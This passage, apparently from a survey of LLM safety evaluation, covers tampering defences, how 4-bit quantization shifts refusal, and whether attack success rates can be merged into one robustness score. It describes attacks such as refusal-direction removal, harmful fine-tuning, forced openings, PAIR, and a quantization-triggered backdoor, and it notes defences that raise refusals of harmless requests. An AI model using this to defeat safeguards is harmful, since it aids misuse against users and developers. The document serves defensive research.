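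The size of the effect also varied widely. In small models, TAR reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 70% to 26% on Qwen but only from 93% to 76% on Gemma. A defence can also help on one surface and fail on another within the same model. On Qwen, SEAM reduced the ASR of the same attack from 70% to 16%, but the ASR under prefill rose from 27% to 34%.

Kuo and colleagues then built a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training. In a second experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they compared it with the others under both kinds of tampering:

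| Defence | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after removal of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART reduced the success rate of the attack it trained against by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best result against fine-tuning and nearly the best against removal of the refusal direction, but both attacks still succeeded on a large share of requests. ART also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11% on a small Gemma model.

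The 83% for TAR is hard to reconcile with the 26% in the first experiment, which used the same base model and benchmark. The second experiment used a different judge, and the undefended model's ASR also rose, from 85% to 99%. The paper's TAR results on another benchmark are also inconsistent, at 33% in one table and 77% in another. In both main experiments, TAR did better than SEAM, and SEAM did slightly better than no defence, so the ranking is more believable than the size of TAR's advantage.

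The best case for defence transfer is therefore TAR, which gives partial protection against an attack it didn't train on, but with substantial drawbacks. Protection doesn't transfer in the other direction for ART, ReFAT and RR, which all act on activations and don't preserve refusal under malicious fine-tuning. Damage spreads more easily than protection, since harmful fine-tuning made all three of Pandey and colleagues' prompt attacks more successful. This asymmetry makes sense if different attacks target the same refusal behaviour. An attack that weakens that behaviour makes all the others easier, while a defence usually blocks only one.

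Kuo and colleagues argue that lasting protection will require removing harmful knowledge from the model, since a defence that only strengthens refusal leaves that knowledge for the next attack to extract. Removal would be a good reason to expect protection against one attack to extend to others, but existing unlearning methods haven't achieved it. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered much of the supposedly deleted biology knowledge from nearly all of the models they tested.

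## Quantization and its uneven effect on refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to fit particular training text, whereas quantization changes nearly all of them slightly without targeting any behaviour. People quantize models to save memory, since a 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter as much as the original. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command. Developers usually test the originals, so if a copy refuses different requests, their tests won't show the difference.

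### Rounding the weights

The simplest method divides the weights into small groups and spaces the allowed values evenly between each group's minimum and maximum. With $b$ bits, the step from one allowed value to the next is

$$s = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^b-1}$$

Suppose a group contains the weights −0.30, −0.12, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.45. The range is 0.75, so 4 bits allow sixteen values, 0.05 apart. The weights become −0.30, −0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45, with errors of 0, +0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0. With 8 bits, the 256 allowed values are about 0.003 apart, and no error can exceed 0.0015.

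Other methods space the values differently or, like the common 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose them. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain quite different errors.

An attacker can also exploit rounding deliberately, whereas any effect of routine quantization on refusal is unintended. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* describes models whose weights the attacker prepares in advance, so that they seem safe at full precision and become exploitable only after someone quantizes them. Testing only the full-precision model wouldn't reveal the problem.

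### Which decisions are likely to change

Rounding should matter most for decisions that were already close. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this for reward models, which score replies so that developers can train on the better ones. If a model prefers one reply to another by a margin $m$, and quantization adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to that margin, the preference reverses with probability

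$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a standard deviation gives a 31% chance of a flip, and a margin of two gives 2.3%. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below two standard deviations. The formula worked less well for models used as judges. For one of them it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did.

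If refusal works similarly, random errors could still push a model in one direction overall. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 300 requests and narrowly fulfils 100, and rounding flips a fifth of each. The quantized copy then fulfils 60 requests that the original refused and refuses 20 that the original fulfilled, so it fulfils 40 more overall. Any other error of the same size would probably shift the model in the same direction, which would make the direction a property of the model. Alternatively, the direction could depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and two copies of one model could shift in opposite directions. Kaya tries to distinguish these explanations experimentally.

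### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared three chat models of three or four billion weights with their quantized copies. In one test, the models had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. In the other, they received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. These are the changes in compliance at 4 bits, in percentage points:

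| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of the six changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2% for Qwen2.5-3B with a forced opening, and fell from 45.0% to 34.8% for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts.

The direction of the Qwen2.5-3B result is more certain than its size. When Kaya labelled a sample of replies without knowing which copy had produced them, the estimated rise was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge came from replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as the model began to comply. Kaya counted many of these as harmful, while the judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself.

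The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original, but it also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5%). Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests in that style, which doesn't mean it became better at recognising harm.

Each shift also appeared in only one of the two original tests, so a tester who used just one would have missed a shift. Neither Llama-3.2-3B nor Qwen2.5-3B shifted significantly when Kaya forced them to begin their replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is".

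### What the 8-bit copies show

Quantization changes many individual answers even when it doesn't change the overall rate. Let $n_+$ be the number of requests that only the copy fulfils, $n_-$ the number that only the original fulfils, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{n_+-n_-}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{churn} = \frac{n_++n_-}{n}$$

For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with a forced opening, $n_+$ was 68 and $n_-$ was 33, giving a shift of 6.2 points and a churn of 18.0%. The 8-bit copy had a churn of 9.6% but a shift of only 0.7 points. Running the original a second time produced identical text, so the software wasn't adding randomness. The tiny 8-bit errors were enough to change an occasional early word, after which some replies diverged from the original's.

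A changed answer is poor evidence that quantization has weakened a model. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reports that up to 21% of responses in tests of social bias switched between biased and unbiased after quantization, although the overall score stayed the same.

Some audits count changes in only one direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, studies the effect of rounding a model's temporary memory of earlier tokens rather than its weights. They report that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its ability to predict text hardly changed. But their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance, and it doesn't subtract changes in the other direction, so some of the 15.2% could be churn that new refusals offset.

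### Does the pattern of the error matter, or only its size?

To answer this, Kaya made full-precision models with artificial errors as large as the real 4-bit ones. If $W$ is a matrix of original weights and $E$ is its rounding error, the 4-bit copy is $W+E$. The mirror image, $W-E$, moves every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. Three other versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random noise. Kaya also built $W+\tfrac{1}{2}E$ and $W+2E$. Each version faced the test in which its model had shifted:

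| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image of the error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Compliance changed almost in proportion to the real error, rising about 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and falling about 7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. The mirror image of that error moved both estimates the other way, though neither change was significant on its own. This is good evidence against the explanation that any error of this size pushes the models in their usual direction, because the mirror image and the random errors would then have done so too.

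The comparison with artificial errors is weaker evidence that rounding errors are special. The six artificial errors changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The 4-bit copy's change of −10.3 points is less than two standard deviations from their average, so ordinary rounding may be a large draw from the same distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B the gap is nearly three standard deviations, but six draws give only a rough estimate of the spread. All three shuffled errors also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance, by 4.8 points on average, so part of the 4-bit copy's drop may not depend on where each error falls.

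On this reading, quantization has no general tendency to weaken or strengthen refusal, and each 4-bit copy is something like a ticket in a lottery. Kaya's tests of other 4-bit formats fit it fairly well:

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
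| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general ability explains the differences. Kaya measured that loss as the drop in the probability that each quantized copy assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4 caused the largest loss on every model but didn't shift Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate. The version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error had almost no loss, yet it complied 5.8 points less often. Testing only how well that version predicts text would probably not have revealed the change.

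### Movement along the refusal direction

If refusal depends on how far a request's activations lie along the refusal direction, rounding could change behaviour by shifting the activations along that direction. Kaya's measurements appear at first to support this. The 4-bit rounding error lowered the average projection onto the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-3B, which became more compliant, and raised it slightly in Llama-3.2-3B, which became less compliant. Reversing the sign of the error moved the projections the other way.

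But the projection often moved without a change in behaviour. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it fell by 0.80 with a forced opening and by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, where compliance didn't rise. MXFP4 and one of the random errors also lowered it by more than 0.6 with a forced opening, without raising compliance. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error reduced compliance the most but moved the projection towards compliance. Across all the versions, the Spearman correlation between the changes in projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (barely significant).

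One possible reason is that rounding changes every layer, including the later ones that turn the refusal signal into words. The signal and the level needed for a refusal could therefore both fall. Kaya's analysis measured only the projections, so it can't test this explanation. But it does suggest that assuming a fixed threshold leaves out much of what happens when all the weights change at once.

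### Why the audits disagree

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether someone could skip safety tests on a quantized copy that still writes well. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. A combination counted as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine qualified, and seven of those were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points.

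The llama.cpp formats did much better. At four or more bits, none changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points according to the judge, although one Q4_K_M copy still failed the study's wider safety checks. This agrees with Kaya, who found no significant shift with Q4_K_M in either model tested.

The two studies conflict over AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 22.7 points and GPTQ lowered it by 20.9. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ copy complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied less often. The studies used different prompts and different software to make the copies. Copies made with the same method can have different rounding errors, so both results could be right about the particular files tested.

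The largest falls in refusal probably overstate the danger. They came from Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality scores rose by about 8 points after quantization, an improvement that rounding is unlikely to cause. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, from the same project, attributes these gains to degenerate output. A model that produces repetitive text no longer refuses, but its output may not help anyone do harm. This doesn't explain why Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B also lost refusals under both methods, since their quality scores were almost unchanged.

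Kadadekar also looked for warning signs inside the models. In every quantized copy, even those that had lost most of their refusals, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's. The neurons most associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this gap was no larger in the dangerous copies than in the rest. Like Kaya's projections, these measurements couldn't replace testing the model's replies.

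*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found uneven damage within a single model. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%, and 19.0% of unsafe requests, up from 14.7%. With AWQ, the rate for unsafe requests fell to 11.0%. Each figure comes from 300 prompts, so the rise for deceptive requests is unlikely to be due to chance, but the changes for unsafe requests could easily be noise. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with unsafe requests rose by 20.9 points at 4 bits, but the share of repetitive, incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%.

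The same study tested whether an attacker could write text that affects only the quantized copy. It optimised one string to make 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply and the original refuse, then added it to 426 new requests. The gap in compliance between the two was 35 points when measured by a judge that looks for refusal phrases. Under a stricter judge, which checks whether the reply fulfils the request, the gap was 13.6 points, up from 8.2 without the string. Most of that increase came from the original refusing more often. The copy's compliance rose by only 2 points, from 44.1% to 46.2%, so the attack mainly made the copy sound agreeable without making it fulfil many more requests.

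As in comparisons between different models, a judge can create a false effect if it makes different errors on the copy than on the original, for instance because the copy words its refusals differently. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) estimated the size of this effect in eight models with fewer than two billion weights. On 520 harmful requests per model, a keyword detector recorded an average fall in refusal of 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits. After a correction based on human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance had risen by 2.6 points. The other lost refusals became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. The correction relies on only 100 labelled replies and assumes that, among similar replies, the detector's errors are about equally common at both precisions. If that assumption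 were wrong by 2.6 points, the rise in harmful compliance could disappear or double.

The averages also don't show how widely the eight models differed. Before the correction, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points at 4 bits, while four of the others changed by no more than about a point.

Even 8-bit results need some care. The 8-bit method in this study rounds the model's activations as well as its weights, and its output depends on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. Reordering the requests changed the refusal label on 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's 520 replies at 8 bits, compared with one reply at full precision. The overall refusal rate barely moved because changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, but this churn would mislead anyone who compared individual answers.

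### Quantization and temperature together

The people who run a quantized model also choose a sampling temperature. Suppose quantization alone raises a model's ASR by 6 points and a higher temperature alone raises it by 4. Using both raises the ASR by 10 points if the effects add, but the rise could be much larger if they interact. Testing each change separately would not reveal that larger rise.

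*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1, collecting about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization left the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged or lowered it. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures made the vulnerable models' decisions much less consistent, even when their average ASR changed only modestly.

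Quantization and sampling generally didn't make each other's effects worse. Prasad and Pal's index of combined damage ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and the damage was mostly less than the sum of the two separate effects. This is probably because rounding and sampling flip the same borderline decisions, so each of those decisions adds to the combined damage only once.

Kaya's data support this. Two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, disagreed on 18.9% of the requests with a forced opening. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed on hardly more, 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.

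This is reassuring, at least on average, for someone who wants to test the two settings separately. It doesn't cover stronger decoding attacks, such as hundreds of tries at one request, where a small rise in the chance of success per try can add up.

### Does the original's robustness predict the copy's?

When models differ a lot in how often they give harmful replies, quantization probably preserves their ranking. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 313 harmful requests at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. The models ranked in the same order at all three precisions, and no model's rate of harmful replies changed by as much as 3 percentage points. At full precision, the rates ranged from 2.2% to 90.4%. The top figure widens the range artificially because it comes from a version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed, but the other five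 models still ranged from 2.2% to 34.5%. The requests were plain ones, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to attacks.

Quantization can change which of two models complies more often with jailbreak prompts. On 200 prompts that Kaya used while developing the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and Qwen3-4B 23.5%. At 4 bits, Llama's rate fell to 30.5% and Qwen's rose to 33.5%, reversing their order. The shifts were smaller on the 400 new prompts and would not have reversed a 21.5-point gap.

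How well the original's score predicts the copy's therefore depends on how different the models are. If the originals' ASRs have a standard deviation of $S$ and quantization adds an unrelated shift with a standard deviation of $D$, the correlation between originals and copies is

$$r = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+D^2}}$$

The six 4-bit shifts in Kaya's main tests have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Shifts of that size would give a correlation of 0.95 between ASRs before and after quantization among models whose ASRs have a standard deviation of 18 points, but only 0.45 among close competitors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 6-point estimate is uncertain because it comes from only six shifts in three small models, and larger models may well shift less.

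A buyer can reasonably use full-precision results to tell a robust model from a weak one, especially when the quantized copy is 8-bit. Those results are a poor guide to which of two similar models will be safer at 4 bits, and they aren't enough to certify a particular 4-bit file. Certifying a file requires running it and the full-precision original on the same requests, under each kind of attack that matters.

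## Combining results into one robustness score

Testing a model on all five surfaces produces at least five attack success rates (ASRs), and dozens if each surface is tested with several attacks. Buyers and regulators would rather have one number, but whether one number makes sense depends on what it should measure.

A trait score uses the results as repeated measurements of one underlying tendency, as when a teacher adds up marks on twenty algebra questions to estimate a pupil's skill. The results have to correlate, or there is no common tendency to estimate. An index adds up different things because someone cares about the total. For example, a home insurer adds the risk of fire to the risk of burglary without expecting the same houses to suffer both. The parts of an index needn't correlate, but its weights need a justification because they determine how much a decrease in one risk offsets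 an increase in another.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to combine results into one score. It covers 94 kinds of risk, from misuse of private data to AI systems that copy themselves. There is no reason to expect these risks to correlate, and anyone who merges them into an overall ranking has to decide how many privacy failures are as bad as one case of self-replication.

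### Checking for a single trait

The usual check on a trait score is a measure of internal consistency called alpha. If a score averages $k$ surfaces, rescaled to equal variance, and the mean correlation between pairs of surfaces is $r$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Alpha roughly estimates how well the score would correlate with another score built from $k$ different tests of the same kind. For five surfaces, alpha is $1.5/2.2 = 0.68$ when $r$ is 0.3, and $4/4.2 = 0.95$ when $r$ is 0.8. Nobody knows its value for the five attack surfaces, because no published study has tested all of them on the same models.

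Even a high alpha wouldn't prove that robustness is a single trait. Alpha rises with the number of attacks, so twenty attacks with a mean correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.90. Otherwise it depends only on the average correlation, which can hide separate groups. Suppose a benchmark has five prompt attacks and five tampering attacks. Attacks of the same type correlate at 0.9, and attacks of different types don't correlate at all. The mean correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.4, and alpha is 0.87, although the benchmark measures two unrelated traits.

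Real results can be just as misleading. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 prompt attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025. They didn't calculate alpha, but their results have a mean correlation of about 0.51 between attacks, which makes alpha 0.93. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had nearly the same average ASR (23.2% and 23.6%). Yet ReNeLLM, an attack that hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude and 27.0% on Gemini. GPTFuzzer, which makes variants of ready-made jailbreak prompts, succeeded 1.0% of the time on Claude and 64.0% on Gemini.

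Much of the correlation in these data comes from a wide gap between three resistant models, which averaged less than 24%, and five weak ones, which averaged more than 56%. The average separates those two groups well but is nearly useless for predicting which attack will break a particular model, even when only prompt attacks are considered.

### Two models, several winners

Suppose model X has an ASR of 80% under fine-tuning and 5% on each of the other four surfaces, while model Y has 25% on all five. Which is more robust?

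| Summary | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 25% | X |
| Maximum | 80% | 25% | Y |
| Weighted mean, fine-tuning counts for half | 42.5% | 25% | Y |
| Weighted mean, fine-tuning counts for nothing | 5% | 25% | X |
| Robustness profile | 80% fine-tuning, 5% elsewhere | 25% throughout | Depends on access |

If fine-tuning has a weight of $w$ and the other surfaces share the rest, the models tie when

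$$80w + 5(1-w) = 25$$

which gives a $w$ of about 0.27. The plain mean uses 0.20, so X wins, but only because somebody chose to test five surfaces and count them equally. Splitting fine-tuning into a harmful and a harmless version would give it two sixths of the weight and make Y the winner.

The right choice depends on which surfaces an attacker can reach. If a company hosts the model and offers no fine-tuning service, outsiders can't exploit X's weakness to fine-tuning, and X is clearly better. If the company publishes the weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model, and Y is better.

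Fixed weights suit accidents better than attacks. The number of people who make 4-bit copies of a model probably doesn't depend much on whether they are dangerous, so an index can weight that risk by how common the copies are. Attackers, however, switch to whatever works. If an index gives fine-tuning a small weight because few people attack that way today, that weight will be out of date once attackers learn that fine-tuning succeeds 80% of the time.

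The maximum allows for this, but it is sensitive to noise and ceiling effects. In TamperBench, which reports both averages and worst cases, the worst case hardly separated the undefended models of similar size. The maximum can also understate the worst case, because it assumes that an attacker uses only one surface. If attacks on each surface succeed on an unrelated 25% of requests, an attacker who tries all five against model Y will succeed on $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%, of requests. The same calculation gives 84% for X, so most of Y's advantage disappears.

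All these summaries also depend on the attack budgets, which nobody knows how to equate across surfaces.

### What an average of 78 can hide

The largest attempt at a combined score comes from Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, who ran 46 tests on 121 models. They group the tests into nine areas, such as privacy, code security and resistance to jailbreaks. Each area's score is the plain mean of its tests, and the overall score is the plain mean of the nine areas. The jailbreak score averages three tests, in which a higher figure means more resistance:

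| Model | Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Manipulative prompts | Ciphers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38.0 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.0 | 98.3 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 23.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 |

PAIR succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 62% of the time and the other two attacks almost never did, but a reader who saw only the model's average score of 78 might expect any of them to succeed about a fifth of the time. Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4 Fast have nearly the same average, but Gemma resisted PAIR twice as often and ciphers much less often.

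The PAIR result affects the overall score even less. PAIR is one of three tests in one of nine areas, so its weight is 1/27. If Grok 4.1 Fast had failed every PAIR test, its overall score would have fallen by only 1.4 points.

The nine areas don't measure a single trait. Privacy's mean absolute correlation with the other areas was only 0.13. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with willingness to answer harmless requests, so part of what raises one score lowers the other. The overall score is an index that requires choosing a weight for each area.

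Deniz and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by re-ranking the 15 highest-scoring models with six sets of weights, each meant for a different use, such as healthcare or a coding assistant. Four models came first at least once, GPT-4o ranged from first to fourteenth, and 27% of pairs changed order between one set of weights and another. Some reordering was inevitable because these 15 models were within seven points of one another under equal weights. Across all the models, rankings with random weights had an average Kendall correlation of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking. A buyer can therefore use the overall score to rule out poor models, but not to choose among the best ones.

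### A score that measures change

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, takes a different approach. For its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then disguised by known prompt attacks. The main score is the Resilience Gap,

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

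where $NVR$ is the share of replies that don't violate the benchmark's safety standard. Across all eight models and eleven attacks, violations rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points.

This separates the effect of the attacks from a model's ordinary behaviour, which a plain ASR doesn't. But a small gap doesn't make a model safe. Suppose one model's rate of harmful replies rises from 40% to 42% and another's from 1% to 11%. The first has the smaller gap, although the second is safer with and without an attack. The benchmark's own results include a milder example. Requests about violent crime had the largest gap of any category (15.11 points), and requests for sexual content had a negative one (−2.64). But under attack, the models gave violating replies to similar shares of the two, 16.67% of the first and 17.67% of the second.

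Three models had negative gaps overall, meaning they did better under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the disguised request, the automated judge may not have understood the reply, or the models may have recognised the disguise and refused because of it. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would have an excellent gap even if it answered plain harmful requests.

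On replies that people had labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. If those rates held across the whole benchmark, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of replies, however safe the models were. It flagged fewer than 19% under attack, so the labelled replies must have been harder to judge than most. We therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores. They also don't show whether the judge wrongly flags safe replies more often when requests are disguised than when they are plain, which would inflate the gap.

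The benchmark grades a model by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference model. Half the reference rate or less is "very good", and three times the rate or more is "poor". A 12% violation rate would be "good" if the reference model's rate were 10% and "poor" if it were 4%. This is fine for ranking models within one release, but a buyer can't tell from the grade whether a model is safe enough.

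All eight models have public weights, so anyone can fine-tune, steer or quantize them. The benchmark tests only single text prompts. Its "jailbreak resistance" grade is accurately labeled, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a grade of overall robustness.

### Keeping the measurements separate

Xu and colleagues' framework, Security Cube, uses separate metrics for attacks, defences and judges rather than a combined score. The seven attack metrics include how consistently an attack works, how well it transfers between models and how much it costs. For a defence, the framework measures the reduction in attack success rate, the effect on ordinary tasks and the added cost.

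A table of success rates leaves out how many tokens each attack uses, which matters a great deal when combining results into one score. On Llama-3-8B, an attack called LLM-Adaptive succeeded 97.0% of the time and used about 444,000 tokens per request on average. CodeAttacker, which rewrites the request as a programming task, succeeded 57.5% of the time and used fewer than 900. A well-funded attacker would probably prefer LLM-Adaptive and a casual one CodeAttacker, so a risk index would need different weights for each kind of attacker.

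However, Security Cube describes attacks in more detail than it describes models. It summarizes each model with a row of attack success rates and an average, and it leaves out fine-tuning and prefill attacks.

### Predicting a score from similar models

A combined score might also be useful if it were cheap to predict. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to estimate a new model's ASR from models that someone had already tested. They sent the same prompts to 79 models and converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between models $i$ and $j$ is

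$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $\mu_i$ contains model $i$'s average reply to each one. They used these distances to place the models on an eight-dimensional map, then predicted a new model's ASR from its position.

With 50 of the 2,622 prompts, this method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.87, where random guessing would get about 0.25 and perfect detection 1. Combining it with the new model's own ASR on those 50 prompts raised the score to 0.94. Adding the map to the model's own replies reduced the average error in the predicted ASR by 4.9 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.2 points with 50. Similar models are therefore most useful when there is little direct evidence from the new model.

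Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This suggests that the map captures a general style of responding, which is some evidence that a trait underlies resistance to ordinary jailbreak prompts. Helm and colleagues tested only single prompts, so their result is not evidence about the other attack surfaces. Struppek and colleagues found that models that look alike on single prompts can still differ greatly on forced openings.

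### Are single scores worth publishing?

There is a decent case for a single score. Few people will read the results of more than 5,000 test runs before choosing a model, and a buyer who can't compare profiles may ignore robustness altogether. The full set of tests in *aiXamine* takes one or two days per model, so a quick estimate of the overall score can save money by helping to decide which models to test fully. Public rankings also give developers a reason to improve. Where the component results correlate, averaging them reduces noise. If five results each have an independent error of 3 points, their mean has an error of about 1.3.

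The mean can also give developers the wrong incentive. If model Y's developer cuts its prompt ASR from 25% to 5%, the mean falls by 4 points, but an attacker who can reach the other surfaces will just use one of those. A developer who wants a better mean will work on whichever surface is easiest to fix. Using the maximum instead would remove that incentive, but it would credit only progress on the weakest surface.

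Training to the test can also inflate a robustness score. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, points out that an ASR estimates vulnerability only to a fixed family of attacks. The three jailbreak tests in *aiXamine* use attacks published in 2023, so developers have had years to study them. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 98.6 on these tests, slightly above Claude Haiku 4.5. The score alone doesn't show whether Qwen is that robust or has just learned to recognise three well-known attacks.

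MLCommons keeps its attack prompts and the details of its judge secret to make its score harder to game. It also withholds each model's results by type of attack, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. This leaves buyers with only an overall gap and grades, and no way to find a model's weak point. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the prompts secret but publish the results for each type of attack once the margins of error are reliable.

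### A format the evidence would justify

Since nobody has shown that the five surfaces measure one trait, the main result should be a robustness profile. Suppose a company hosts model X and lets customers fine-tune it. With 200 requests per surface, and details invented for the example, its profile might look like this:

| Surface | Who can reach it | Strongest test and budget | ASR (95% interval) |
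|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any user | Automated rewriting, 20 attempts per request | 5% (3–9%) |
| Decoding | Any user | 100 replies per request | 5% (3–9%) |
| Fine-tuning | Paying customers | 100 harmful examples | 80% (74–85%) |
| Quantization | The company, if it runs a smaller copy | 4-bit copy, same prompt attacks | 5% (3–9%) |
| Activation steering | Company staff | Refusal direction removed | 5% (3–9%) |

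A surface that nobody has tested should stay in the table as "not tested". Leaving it out of an average amounts to assuming that the model does as well there as elsewhere. Each row should also give the result of a typical attack, since the strongest one may break every model. It should include the judge's error rate on a sample of that row's replies. The tester should report how often the model refuses harmless requests and how it scores on a test of general ability, because a model that refuses too much or can do little may look robust.

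The profile also has to specify the system prompt. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, and its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

Averaging results within one attack surface is reasonable if the attacks have a high alpha on models similar to those being compared, and if the worst result is reported next to the average. The five prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' 65-model experiment would easily meet the first condition, with an alpha of at least 0.95, but that figure is for versions of a single model.

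Anyone who still wants a single score across attack surfaces should call it a risk index, publish and justify the weights, and calculate it separately for hosted and downloadable versions. They should also report how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking. For example, model X ranks above model Y only if fine-tuning counts for less than 27% of the total, and a buyer can judge whether that is true of their own situation.

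## Using robustness evidence in a safety case

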